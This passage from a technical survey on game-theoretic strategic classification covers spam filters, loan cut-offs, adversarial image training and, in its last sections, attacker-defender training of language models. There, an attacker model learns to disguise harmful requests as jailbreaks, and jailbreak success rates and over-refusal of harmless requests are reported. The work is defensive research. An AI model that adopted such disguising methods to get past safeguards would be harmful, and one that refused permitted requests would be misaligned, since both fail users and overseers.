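| a positive decision | 1 − 2‖w‖ | 1 + 2‖w‖ |
| a correct decision | 1 − 2‖w‖ | 1 − 2‖w‖ |

The middle row has the same form as the uneven margins in the Stackelberg game with linear loss. In the bottom row, the requirement is looser for everyone because users will correct some of the classifier's mistakes themselves.

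Levanon and Rosenfeld show why putting the moved features straight into the ordinary hinge loss works badly. Users who move stop exactly at the boundary, where the score is zero and the loss is 1 whatever the weights are. Many classifiers then look equally good, and the learner loses the benefit of a wide margin. In simulations with users of all three kinds, their loss needed fewer training examples than the naive version to reach nearly the best accuracy.

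Real users may be wrong about what the correct decision is. Suppose each user's belief about their own label is wrong with probability ε. Users close enough to the boundary get the decision they believe in, so the classifier's error rate is

(share of users out of reach of the boundary and misclassified) + ε · (share within reach).

Levanon and Rosenfeld call a task *incentive-aligned* if some classifier is at least as accurate after users move as the best classifier is when they don't. Suppose the best ordinary classifier misclassifies 20% of users. Another classifier has 60% of users within reach of its boundary, and its errors on users out of reach amount to 3% of all users. If ε, the share of users within reach who are misclassified, is 10%, the total error rate is 3% + (60% × 10%) = 9%. This classifier keeps the task aligned until ε exceeds about 28%. The definition depends only on accuracy,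 so a task can count as aligned even if users spend a lot of effort correcting the system.

They also tested a recommendation task with data on 290 shoppers and 300 coats. The simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the classifier would be right about coats they already knew. Training with the strategic loss improved accuracy over the standard hinge loss by 5.7% when shoppers knew 12 coats and by 6.4% when they knew 24. These shoppers chose their changes using the same squared loss as the system. When shoppers used other losses, the gain levelled off at 3.8%. The system therefore benefits from telling users how it works when it shares their interests.

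### The slower side leads

In all these models, the learner moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find their best response, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their mail once a week, the filter will have adapted to each campaign for most of its run. Spammers then do best by choosing mail that will cause the provider to train a filter favourable to them, so they lead.

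In one example from practice, a group of ride-sharing drivers switched off their apps together. The platform's algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers came back online.

In a zero-sum game, neither side is worse off as the follower, because the follower sees the other's action before choosing. But in the newsletter game, both sides wanted to lead. Zrnic and colleagues found two standard learning problems in which the learner and the people both prefer that the people lead.

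One is linear regression. People want high predictions and can all shift their features by a distance of up to B. Suppose the true coefficients form a vector of length 1. If everyone shifts by m in the most profitable direction, a learner that follows shrinks its coefficients by a factor of 1 + m², so the shift raises predictions by m/(1 + m²). This is largest at m = 1. People who lead therefore stop at 1 even if they could go further, because a larger shift would make the learner rely less on their features. With B = 2 the results are:

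| Who leads | Shift | Rise in predictions | Learner's loss above the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| People | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If B is 1 or less, the order of play makes no difference. The gap also depends on the regression having no constant term. With a constant term, the learner could subtract a shift that everyone shares, regardless of who moved first.

The other problem is logistic regression in which only people with a negative label move. Again, neither side loses if the people lead. In simulations, both sides gained when people could move far and at most half of them were qualified, but the advantage disappeared when 90% were qualified or when people could move only half as far.

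These results treat the population as one player with one common shift. A single loan applicant who holds back has almost no influence on the next model, and loses the benefit of the larger move. Applicants would have to coordinate to lead, as the drivers did, so the results apply better to organised groups than to the separate individuals of the 2015 model. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) finds a similar limit when users try to steer an algorithm by ignoring content they do not want. Only users who give enough weight to the future do this, and their success depends on what other users do.

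### When the effort makes people qualified

Some applicants raise their scores by paying off expensive debts, which makes them better borrowers. Their true label changes along with their features, which makes the bank's task easier. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can then reach exactly zero error from a finite sample, which is impossible in almost every case under standard theory.

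In the loan example, the only perfect cut-off under gaming was 650. If the extra points are real improvements, any cut-off from 600 to 650 is perfect, because everyone who reaches it is qualified by then and everyone who was already qualified can reach it. The bank can therefore overestimate the true threshold of 600 by up to 50 points and still set a perfect cut-off.

Improvement can also make learning harder. In standard theory, a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many points it can label in every possible way. Attias and colleagues prove that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient when people improve:

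- Suppose everyone can reach every point. The learner then needs only one example of a qualified person. It accepts that person's features and nothing else, and everyone moves there and becomes qualified. This works for any class, however complex.
- Suppose the qualified region contains a single unqualified point that the training data does not reveal. Without movement, one point would hardly matter. But if the classifier accepts it, everyone who can move may go there, and under the pessimistic assumption they do.

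The second case explains why they recommend conservative classifiers. Someone the classifier wrongly rejects may still improve and be accepted, but many people can move to a point it wrongly accepts. In their experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one, conservative classifiers often started with more errors, but these fell steeply, sometimes to zero, as simulated applicants became able to improve more.

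### Retraining until nothing changes

A learner that does not know how people will respond can retrain on each new batch of data in the hope that the model stops changing. *Performative prediction*, a generalisation of strategic classification, studies this process by replacing the people with a rule that gives the distribution of data for each model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates its two solutions to equilibria of the games. A *stable* model, which retraining leaves unchanged, corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. An *optimal* model, which has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

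Earlier work had shown that retraining converges if the feedback is weak. In the simplest case, the best model for data z is w = z, and deploying model w produces data g(w), so each round of retraining replaces w with g(w). The rounds converge to a single stable model if g always brings two models closer together, but may not converge if g can push them apart.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even slightly stronger feedback makes finding a stable model as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds for any method, not just retraining, even if the loss is quadratic and the data shifts linearly. They also show that in strategic classification even a locally optimal classifier can be hard to find. More regularisation would weaken the feedback, but it can also remove the equilibria worth finding. Rota Bulò and colleagues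 raised a similar objection to enforcing uniqueness in the Nash game. The hardness results are all worst-case, so special cases such as separable costs can still be easy.

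## When the learner does not know the generator's costs

An email provider can measure its own losses, but it doesn't know how much a spammer earns from a delivered message or loses by rewording one. The Nash and Stackelberg games both depend on this information. In the prediction games for spam, ρ_G, the weight on the generator's movement cost, represents much of it.

### Estimating ρ_G from old mail

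Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_G from data. For each of many combinations of ρ_L and ρ_G, they trained a Nash logistic regression filter on 400 of the oldest messages and scored it on 400 slightly newer ones. They hoped that senders had already changed their mail between the two samples, so that the best-scoring values would also suit later mail.

This worked for ρ_L. For any fixed ρ_G, the value chosen using the newer messages was close to the best one for later mail in all four collections. It failed for ρ_G, which barely affected the F-measure on the newer messages, although both parameters mattered much more on later mail. Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ_G is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the future distribution or some other knowledge of the senders. In the spam experiments they used ρ_G values of 8 and 2, which generally did best on the newer messages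 across a wide range of ρ_L. Because the scores varied so little, these values are closer to sensible defaults than to measurements of any spammer's costs.

More old mail of the same kind would not help much. If the generator has the linear loss and equal cost factors, it sends ẋ = x − w/ρ_G. The provider sees only ẋ, so it can't tell how much of the message is the original x and how much is a reaction to the filter. But if the provider runs two filters, w and w′, against the same campaign, the unknown x cancels out:

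ẋ − ẋ′ = (w′ − w)/ρ_G.

For example, if a feature's value is 0.5 when its weight is 0.5 and 0.7 when its weight is 0.3, then ρ_G is 1. To estimate ρ_G, the provider has to vary the filter and watch what senders do. The cross-validation that Brückner and Scheffer used in 2011 is even less informative, because it compares messages from the same period and so in principle favours a large ρ_G.

### The price of a wrong estimate

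The one-message game from the comparison with minimax training shows how much a wrong estimate of ρ_G can raise the learner's cost. For a general ρ_G, the spammer's best response is ẋ = 1 − w/ρ_G. The next table gives the learner's actual cost for three filters, each designed without knowing the true ρ_G. The last column gives the cost of the best commitment for a learner that knows ρ_G.

| True ρ_G | Stackelberg filter for ρ_G = 1 (w ≈ 0.337) | Minimax filter for ρ_G = 1 (w ≈ 0.553) | Filter that expects no movement (w ≈ 0.571) | Best possible |
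|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.398 | 0.408 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.288 |
| nobody moves | 0.262 | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

If the spammer moves twice as readily as expected, the Stackelberg learner's loss is 0.037 higher than it would have been with the right estimate. The other two filters do far worse, because their larger weights give the spammer enough incentive to push the score below zero. But if the spammer moves half as readily as expected, the Stackelberg filter is the worst of the three, and its disadvantage is even larger if nobody moves at all.

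One example with convenient numbers doesn't establish a general ranking, and a minimax learner that assumed a more mobile attacker would have chosen a different weight. The example does agree with Tong and colleagues' regression experiments, where overestimating the attacker did less harm than underestimating it. Here, planning for ρ_G = 1 adds 0.014 to the learner's loss if the true value is 2, and 0.037 if it is 0.5.

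### A prior over possible generators

A learner that is unsure of ρ_G can spread its bets. Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, let the learner hold a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the attacker's goal. Suppose the generator is of type k with probability p_k, and each type has its own cost function θ_G,k. The generator knows its type and the learner doesn't. A *Bayesian equilibrium* consists of one filter w* and one response Ẋ_k* for each type, such that

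- w* minimises the expected cost Σ_k p_k·θ_L(w, Ẋ_k*), and
- each Ẋ_k* minimises θ_G,k(w*, Ẋ).

In the one-message game, suppose ρ_G is 0.5 or 2 with equal probability and both players move at once. The only equilibrium has w ≈ 0.432. The generator moves the message to 0.137 if ρ_G is 0.5 and to 0.784 if ρ_G is 2. If the learner knew ρ_G, the Nash weights would be 0.353 for ρ_G = 0.5 and 0.567 for ρ_G = 2. Replacing the prior with its average, 1.25, would give a weight of 0.532, which is too high. The generator's response depends on 1/ρ_G, so using the average ρ_G underestimates how far the message moves on average.

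For regression, Großhans and colleagues characterise conditions under which exactly one Bayesian equilibrium exists. Their experiments compare its model with the Nash model, the minimax model and ordinary linear regression. For Nash logistic regression, a condition follows from the 2012 uniqueness proof if the prior has finitely many values of ρ_G. The proof already treats each message as a separate player, so it can also treat each type's version of a message as one, with its weight r_i multiplied by p_k. The sufficient condition then becomes

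ρ_L ≥ n · Σ_i c_L,i·c_G,i · E[1/ρ_G],

where E denotes the average under the prior. With equal cost factors, ρ_L must be at least the average of 1/ρ_G. A small chance of a very mobile generator can dominate this average. A 1% chance that ρ_G is 0.01, for instance, adds 1 to the required ρ_L.

In the one-message game, a prior over the generator's type helps the learner much less than knowing the type would. If the learner commits first, its best weight under the same prior is 0.283, with an expected cost of 0.366. The filter for ρ_G = 1 has an expected cost of 0.370, while a learner that could find out the type before choosing would have an expected cost of 0.345. Using the prior therefore achieves less than a fifth of the reduction that knowing the type would. The result also depends on the prior, and a provider with no data on spammers' costs has little to base one on.

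The number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a further difficulty. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, describe the equilibrium classifiers with few parameters and train them by stochastic programming, a standard method for optimising under uncertainty. Their error bounds do not depend on the number of possible attacks, and the method does not require knowledge of how non-attackers behave. They illustrate it with simulations, including a credit-card fraud game built from public data.

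### Learning from observed responses

If the learner can change its classifier often, it can learn from how people react. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that knows neither people's original features nor their costs, both of which can differ from person to person. In each round the learner publishes a linear classifier w, one person responds with features ẋ, and the learner sees ẋ and then the true label. As in the loan example, a high score is favourable.

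The guarantee rests on several assumptions about these people:

- Only people with a negative label, such as spammers, change their features. Everyone else presents x unaltered.
- A strategic person maximises w·ẋ − f(ẋ − x), so each further rise in the score is worth the same to them.
- The movement cost f is convex, positive for any actual move, and homogeneous of some degree r > 1, meaning that a move twice as long costs 2^r times as much. Squared distance qualifies. Plain distance does not, because a person who gained from one step would then gain from every further step and never stop.
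- The order in which people arrive, and their features and costs, do not depend on the learner's earlier choices.

The first three assumptions make the learner's problem convex. With f(v) = ½ρ_G‖v‖², the best response raises a strategic person's score to w·x + ‖w‖²/ρ_G, which is convex in w. The logistic and hinge losses for a negative label are convex and increasing in the score, so the loss after the response is also convex in w. If qualified people also moved, the problem could become non-convex, as it can with legitimate mail in the Stackelberg game with linear loss.

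The learner still can't compute the gradient of its loss on strategic people, since it does not know how they would have responded to a slightly different w. It gets around this by experimenting:

1. Draw a random direction S of length 1 and publish w + δS, where δ is a small number.
2. Observe the response, the label and the loss.
3. If the person was not strategic, compute the gradient as usual. Otherwise use (d/δ)·loss·S, where d is the number of features.
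4. Move w against this gradient and, if necessary, return it to the allowed set.

With a single feature, S is +1 or −1, and the average of the estimate is [loss(w + δ) − loss(w − δ)]/(2δ), which is roughly the slope of the loss. One estimate is very noisy, but the errors average out over many rounds. The method searches directly for a classifier that does well after people have responded, without ever estimating their costs.

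Dong and colleagues measure success by *Stackelberg regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss that the best fixed classifier in hindsight would have had if people had responded to it instead. The expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √d·T^(3/4) if a constant share of people are strategic, and no faster than √T if nobody is. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero in both cases, and if the people come from a fixed distribution, the learner approaches the Stackelberg solution.

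Learning can be slow. In the strategic case, the upper bound on average regret falls as √d/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, the bound reaches 0.1 after 100 million rounds, though actual learning may be faster. Feedback may also be missing, because a bank that turns down an applicant doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. A large spammer who returns every day could break the remaining assumption by deliberately responding badly to mislead the learner.

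### Preparing for a set of plausible costs

A learner that experiments must try inferior classifiers on real people. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, object that this is often too expensive, unethical or impossible, for example in financial regulation or school testing. Even if the average loss is low, one bad round can do serious harm. They therefore study a learner that must choose a single classifier without seeing any responses.

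A learner that does not know the generator's costs might pick one plausible cost function, but even a small mistake in that choice can cause large errors. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different cost matrices, which determine the cost of changing each feature, there is a population on which a perfect classifier exists under each matrix. But every classifier that is perfect under the first matrix has an error rate of ε under the second, and every classifier that is perfect under the second has an error rate of 1 − ε under the first. The proof allows any ε up to ½, where both error rates match random guessing.

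In the loan example, suppose every unqualified applicant has a score of 595 and every qualified one has 605. If applicants can gain 50 points, the perfect cut-offs run from 645 to just below 655. If they can gain only 40, the perfect cut-offs run from 635 to just below 645. These ranges do not overlap, so a bank that assumes 50 when the true gain is 40 rejects all the qualified applicants, and a bank that assumes 40 when the true gain is 50 accepts all the unqualified ones.

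This population is chosen to maximize the number of errors the mistake causes. With the evenly spread applicants of the original loan example, a cut-off of 650 produces 20 errors if applicants can gain 40 points. Ignoring their behaviour and keeping the cut-off at 600 would produce 40 errors.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose minimax training, which chooses the classifier with the smallest loss under the worst cost function in a plausible set. The people being classified still act in their own interest. In the example below, the bank believes that applicants can gain between 40 and 60 points.

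| Cut-off | Reason for choosing it | Errors, gain of 40 | Errors, gain of 50 | Errors, gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | nobody moves | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 650 | everyone can gain exactly 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 647 | gains between 40 and 60 are all plausible | 14 | 3 | 13 |

The robust cut-off makes slightly more errors in the middle case but reduces the largest number of errors across the three cases from 20 to 14. The cut-off of 550, which guards against every movement of up to 50 points in either direction, makes at least 90 errors in each case. Most of the improvement over ordinary minimax training comes from knowing which way applicants want to move, and the learner does not need their exact costs to know this.

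Neither end of the plausible range is always the worst for the bank, because a low cost helps unqualified applicants get in and a high cost keeps qualified ones out. When only spam moves, the worst case is the most mobile spammer, so in the one-message game with ρ_G between 0.5 and 2, the robust filter is the Stackelberg filter for 0.5, with w ≈ 0.206. Its loss is never more than 0.402, but if ρ_G is 2, its loss is 0.348, compared with 0.288 for the best filter. If the plausible range is too wide, the learner can become almost as pessimistic as in ordinary minimax training.

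For linear classifiers, the calculation uses Levanon and Rosenfeld's strategic hinge loss, but replaces their shift of 2‖w‖ with D(w), the largest score increase that is worth its cost to anyone. D(w) depends on the cost function and is larger when the classifier relies on features that are easy to change. For qualified people the loss is max{0, 1 − w·x − D(w)}, which is not convex because of the term −D(w). Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make it convex by adding a penalty proportional to D(w). If the penalty is exactly D(w), a qualified person's loss becomes max{D(w), 1 − w·x}, which is convex. Their algorithms then approach the minimax solution of the penalised problem, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps. They also prove a bound on the error rate for new people that holds for every cost function in the set at once, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true cost function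 as long as the set contains it.

### Costs that depend on the classifier

The classifier may also change the true cost. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's costs and that its choice of weights will affect next year's. It can't predict the exact effect, so it considers a set of possible future costs that depends on this year's weights. It chooses the weights that minimise this year's loss plus next year's loss under the worst costs in that set, assuming it can choose a new classifier once it knows next year's costs.

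Alhanouti and colleagues compared this college with one that ignores its effect on future costs. They simulated applicants from published statistics on test scores and extracurricular activities. The table gives averages per 100 applicants.

| | Year 1, looks ahead | Year 1, ignores the effect | Year 2, looks ahead | Year 2, ignores the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 26.8 | 25.9 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
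| Unqualified applicants who alter features | 13.4 | 24.6 | 2.3 | 16.5 |
| Qualified applicants who alter features | 23.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The college that looks ahead makes slightly more errors in the first year and far fewer in the second, because its weights make gaming harder for the next applicants. But qualified applicants in the first year have to alter their features much more often to get in.

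The size of the benefit depends on an assumed link between weights and costs. In the simulation, a larger weight on a feature allows the cost of manipulating that feature to fall. In the test-optional example, the opposite happened: test preparation became cheaper when colleges gave tests less weight. The set of future costs also depends on the absolute size of the weights, even though halving all of them would not change any decision. Unless something else fixes their scale, a college in this model could make future gaming appear more costly just by rescaling its formula.

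To make the problem solvable, Alhanouti and colleagues also replace D(w) with a simpler upper bound, so the college overestimates how far applicants can raise their scores. They regard this as an advantage where admitting an unqualified applicant is worse than rejecting a qualified one. Where both errors matter equally, the overestimate can be harmful. In the loan example, a bank that expects a gain of 60 points when the true gain is 40 sets its cut-off at 660 and rejects 40 qualified applicants.

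The experiment gives stronger evidence for looking ahead than for robustness to unknown costs. The rival college knew the current costs in both years, and the simulation drew the second-year costs from the same kind of set that the forward-looking college had planned for. A test of robustness would need costs measured from real applicants, including some outside that set.

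## Neural networks and language models trained against an attacker with its own objective

Researchers who train neural networks against an attacker have moved away from zero-sum games for two unrelated reasons. In image classification, the attacker's goal is the exact opposite of the learner's, but an attacker that maximizes the smooth loss used in place of classification error may fail to cause errors. In language model training, researchers set both players' rewards and deliberately choose ones that don't sum to zero.

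### A high loss without a mistake

A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial training* is minimax training against such changes, in which the attacker may alter each image within a limit ε. Ideally, the two players would compete over the share of misclassified images, but gradient methods need a smooth loss, so both players use a surrogate. This is usually the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The learner minimises it and the attacker maximises it.

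*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) argues that the surrogate loss, cross-entropy, suits the learner but not the attacker. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The learner can therefore rule out an error by pushing the loss below 0.69, but the attacker can raise the loss above 0.69 without causing one. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class 11% and no other class more than 10%. Its answer is right, but its loss is 2.21. If it instead gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%, its answer is wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises the loss would choose the first outcome.

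Robey and colleagues also construct a case with three classes and an input of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The network gives the classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), class 1 is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker's move | Scores of the three classes | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | right |
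| (0, 0.8), which maximises the cross-entropy | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.970 | right |
| (0.57, 0.57), which maximises one wrong class's lead | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.920 | wrong |

The first attack narrows the correct class's lead over both other classes, but neither overtakes it. The second attack targets only class 3 and moves it ahead of the other two.

With only two classes, cross-entropy always rises with the wrong class's lead over the correct class, so both attackers would choose the same move. The spam filters in earlier sections therefore did not have this problem.

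### The attacker maximises the margin

Let f_j(x) be the score of class j and y the correct class. The *negative margin* M_j(x) = f_j(x) − f_y(x) is positive when class j beats the correct class. Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise this margin while the learner still minimises the cross-entropy ℓ. The result is a bilevel programme:

min over w of the average of ℓ(f(x_i + η_i*), y_i),

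where η_i* maximises the largest M_j(x_i + η) over all wrong classes j and all changes η of size at most ε.

If the largest margin is positive, η_i* causes an error; otherwise, no allowed change makes a wrong class beat the correct one. The attacker's new objective, which has gradients, is therefore an exact replacement for the classification error.

Their attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

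1. For each wrong class, repeatedly adjust the image to raise that class's margin, and return to the allowed set after every step.
2. Compare the resulting margins and keep the image with the largest one.

The training method, BETA-AT, then computes the cross-entropy on that image and adjusts the network to reduce it.

As written, this last step treats the attacker's change as fixed. In zero-sum training, doing so generally gives the right gradient, because the attacker has already maximised the learner's loss, so a small shift in its choice has no first-order effect on that loss. The BETA attacker maximises something else, so the step leaves out part of the network's influence on the attack. Benfield and colleagues' spam filters had the same omission.

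A network whose worst-case cross-entropy is below log 2 has no adversarial examples within the limit, because any allowed change that causes an error gives a cross-entropy of at least log 2. Robey and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they claim that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness. This guarantee requires the attacker to find the true maximum, which a gradient search on a neural network may miss, but BETA depends on the same kind of search. Using the margin gives the learner a tighter bound, 0.920 instead of 0.970 in the example. The margin matters more for testing, where counting successful attacks that maximize cross-entropy would wrongly record the network in the example as robust.

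### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary adversarial training on this task suffers from *robust overfitting*, where accuracy under attack peaks and then falls as training continues. The table therefore gives the accuracy, in percent, of both the best and the last saved version of each network. PGD is the standard training method based on cross-entropy, TRADES is a variant of it, and APGD is a stronger attack than the 40-step one.

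| Training (steps per attack) | Unaltered images, last | 40-step attack, best | 40-step attack, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 83.2 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES (10) | 81.4 | 47.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| BETA-AT (10) | 85.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT (20) | 81.7 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

BETA-AT hardly overfits, but with ten steps, its best version is no more robust than the best PGD version. Its main benefit is therefore that the learner doesn't need to stop training at the right moment. PGD's overfitting looks less serious under the stronger attack, where it lowers robustness by 1.7 points instead of 6.5. BETA-AT is much slower to train because it runs nine searches for every image, one for each wrong class.

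When used to test other people's networks, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine leading models and ran about five times as fast. APGD-T, an existing attack that also aims at specific wrong classes, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine with the same number of steps. For testing, researchers had thus already largely solved the problem that Robey and colleagues explained.

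These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in that comparison, a much larger network was the strongest, keeping about 70.7% accuracy under attack. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes the same argument and describes BETA-AT's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

### Two language models with different rewards

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, but users can often disguise a request so that the model answers it. Some researchers now train a second language model, the attacker, to write disguised requests while the first model, the defender (the learner in this game), is trained to handle them.

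*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this game called AdvGame. Each round starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites it without changing its intent, and the defender replies without seeing the original. A third language model acts as judge and rewards the players as follows.

| Original request | The defender's reward is for | The attacker's reward is for |
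|---|---|---|
| harmful | deflecting | complying |
| harmless | complying | deflecting |

*Deflecting* means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information without answering the request. The judge assesses how well the defender's reply deflects or how fully it complies, and both players' rewards depend on that reply.

A simpler design would pay the attacker whenever the defender fails. Paulus and colleagues reject it because the attacker could then succeed by making the defender write gibberish, which neither deflects nor complies. Suppose the judge gives a good reply 9 points and a useless one 0. The rewards for a harmful request are then:

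| Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| deflects | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gets the same reward for gibberish as for a harmful answer. If confusing the defender is easier, the attacker will learn to do that, and the defender will get little practice with realistic disguises. In AdvGame, neither player gets any reward for gibberish. The two rewards add up to 9 for either clear reply, so the players remain strictly opposed over whether the defender complies.

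Unlike the honest senders in the spam game, the AdvGame attacker tries to get harmless requests turned down. The purpose is to give the defender harmless requests that look suspicious, on which it would lose if it deflected everything.

### Staying near the starting point

Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If p(t) is the probability that a player now writes text t, and p₀(t) the probability under its starting model, the player maximises the average of

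R(t) − β·log(p(t)/p₀(t)).

R is the reward, and β, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. For the attacker, the penalty works like the movement cost in the spam game, because it is large for text that the attacker's starting model would almost never write. This keeps the attacker's prompts readable.

If a player could set every probability separately, its best choice would be p(t) proportional to p₀(t)·e^(R(t)/β). Suppose β = 0.1, and a defender starts out complying with a disguised harmful request 70% of the time and deflecting it 30% of the time. If deflecting earns 0.5 more, the odds of complying fall from 7:3 to (7/3)·e⁻⁵, or a probability of about 1.5%. Training therefore makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

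Both models learn in the same loop:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request. The judge discards any that change its intent.
2. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version, and the judge picks the better one.
3. If both versions remain, the judge compares their winning replies to decide which version was the better attack. If only one remains, it wins automatically.
4. Each model is trained to make its winning texts more likely and its losing texts less likely, relative to its starting model.
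5. A running average of each model's weights writes the texts for the next round.

The judge chooses between pairs because language models are better at comparing two texts than at giving a single text a reliable score. In the main version, the loss for a winning text a and a losing text b is

−log σ(β·[log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the loss of *direct preference optimisation*, a common way of training language models on comparisons.

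### What the proofs cover

The uniqueness theorem for spam filters requires convex losses, but the losses used here are not convex in a network's weights. Paulus and colleagues prove uniqueness for a simplified game in which each player can set the probability of every text separately. The average reward is then linear in these probabilities, and the penalty is strongly convex. The defender therefore has one best way to answer each prompt, however often the attacker sends it, and the attacker has one best strategy against those answers.

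The proof assumes that the defender's reply can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the trained defender receives only the rewritten prompt. Its best reply to an ambiguous prompt depends on how often that prompt hides a harmful request, which the attacker controls. The proof therefore leaves out the deception that the attacker learns. If the defender receives only the prompt and texts have a maximum length, a fixed-point argument like the one for spam filters still shows that the simplified game has an equilibrium, but there may be more than one.

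Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, study a zero-sum game in which the defender receives a negative reward for an unsafe reply and zero for a refusal. They prove that at any Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The defender can guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so its average reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If it replied unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send only that prompt and make the average negative.

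This argument requires an attacker that exploits every kind of failure. The AdvGame attacker is not rewarded for making the defender write nonsense, so its training does not push it to expose that weakness.

Self-RedTeam, the training method Liu and colleagues use, departs from the setting of their theorem. One network plays both attacker and defender, so the players can't choose their strategies independently. The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the original intent. The bonus depends only on the attacker's prompt, so on its own it would leave the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. But the attacker may avoid a damaging prompt to keep its bonus, and the safety argument does not cover prompts the attacker avoids for this reason.

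Neither paper proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues observed stable learning curves when they trained on comparisons, but strong fluctuations when they trained on numerical scores with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each text's score with those of other attempts at the same task. They stopped every run after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, so even in the stable runs, one or both models might still have been able to improve.

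### Safety and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared them with the original versions and with Self-RedTeam. In the table below, the HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN columns give the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The next column gives the percentage of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness, and higher is better.

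| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

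The Qwen model's results are clearly better than the baseline's, though it rejects a few more harmless requests. The Llama model rejects almost a third of harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker, which produced too few convincing examples of harmless requests that look harmful. Llama also remains vulnerable on DAN. Three other published defences, trained on a closely related model, let through at most 1% of the DAN requests but scored no higher than 22.1 on Arena-Hard.

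The researchers also tried automated attacks that adapt to the model under test. Two methods that write readable text succeeded in 7.2% and 10.0% of cases against the AdvGame version of Qwen, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam. A method that can produce unreadable text succeeded in 25.3% of cases against AdvGame, slightly more than the 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. This fits the penalty, which keeps the attacker from writing unreadable text during training.

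### How much the different rewards contribute

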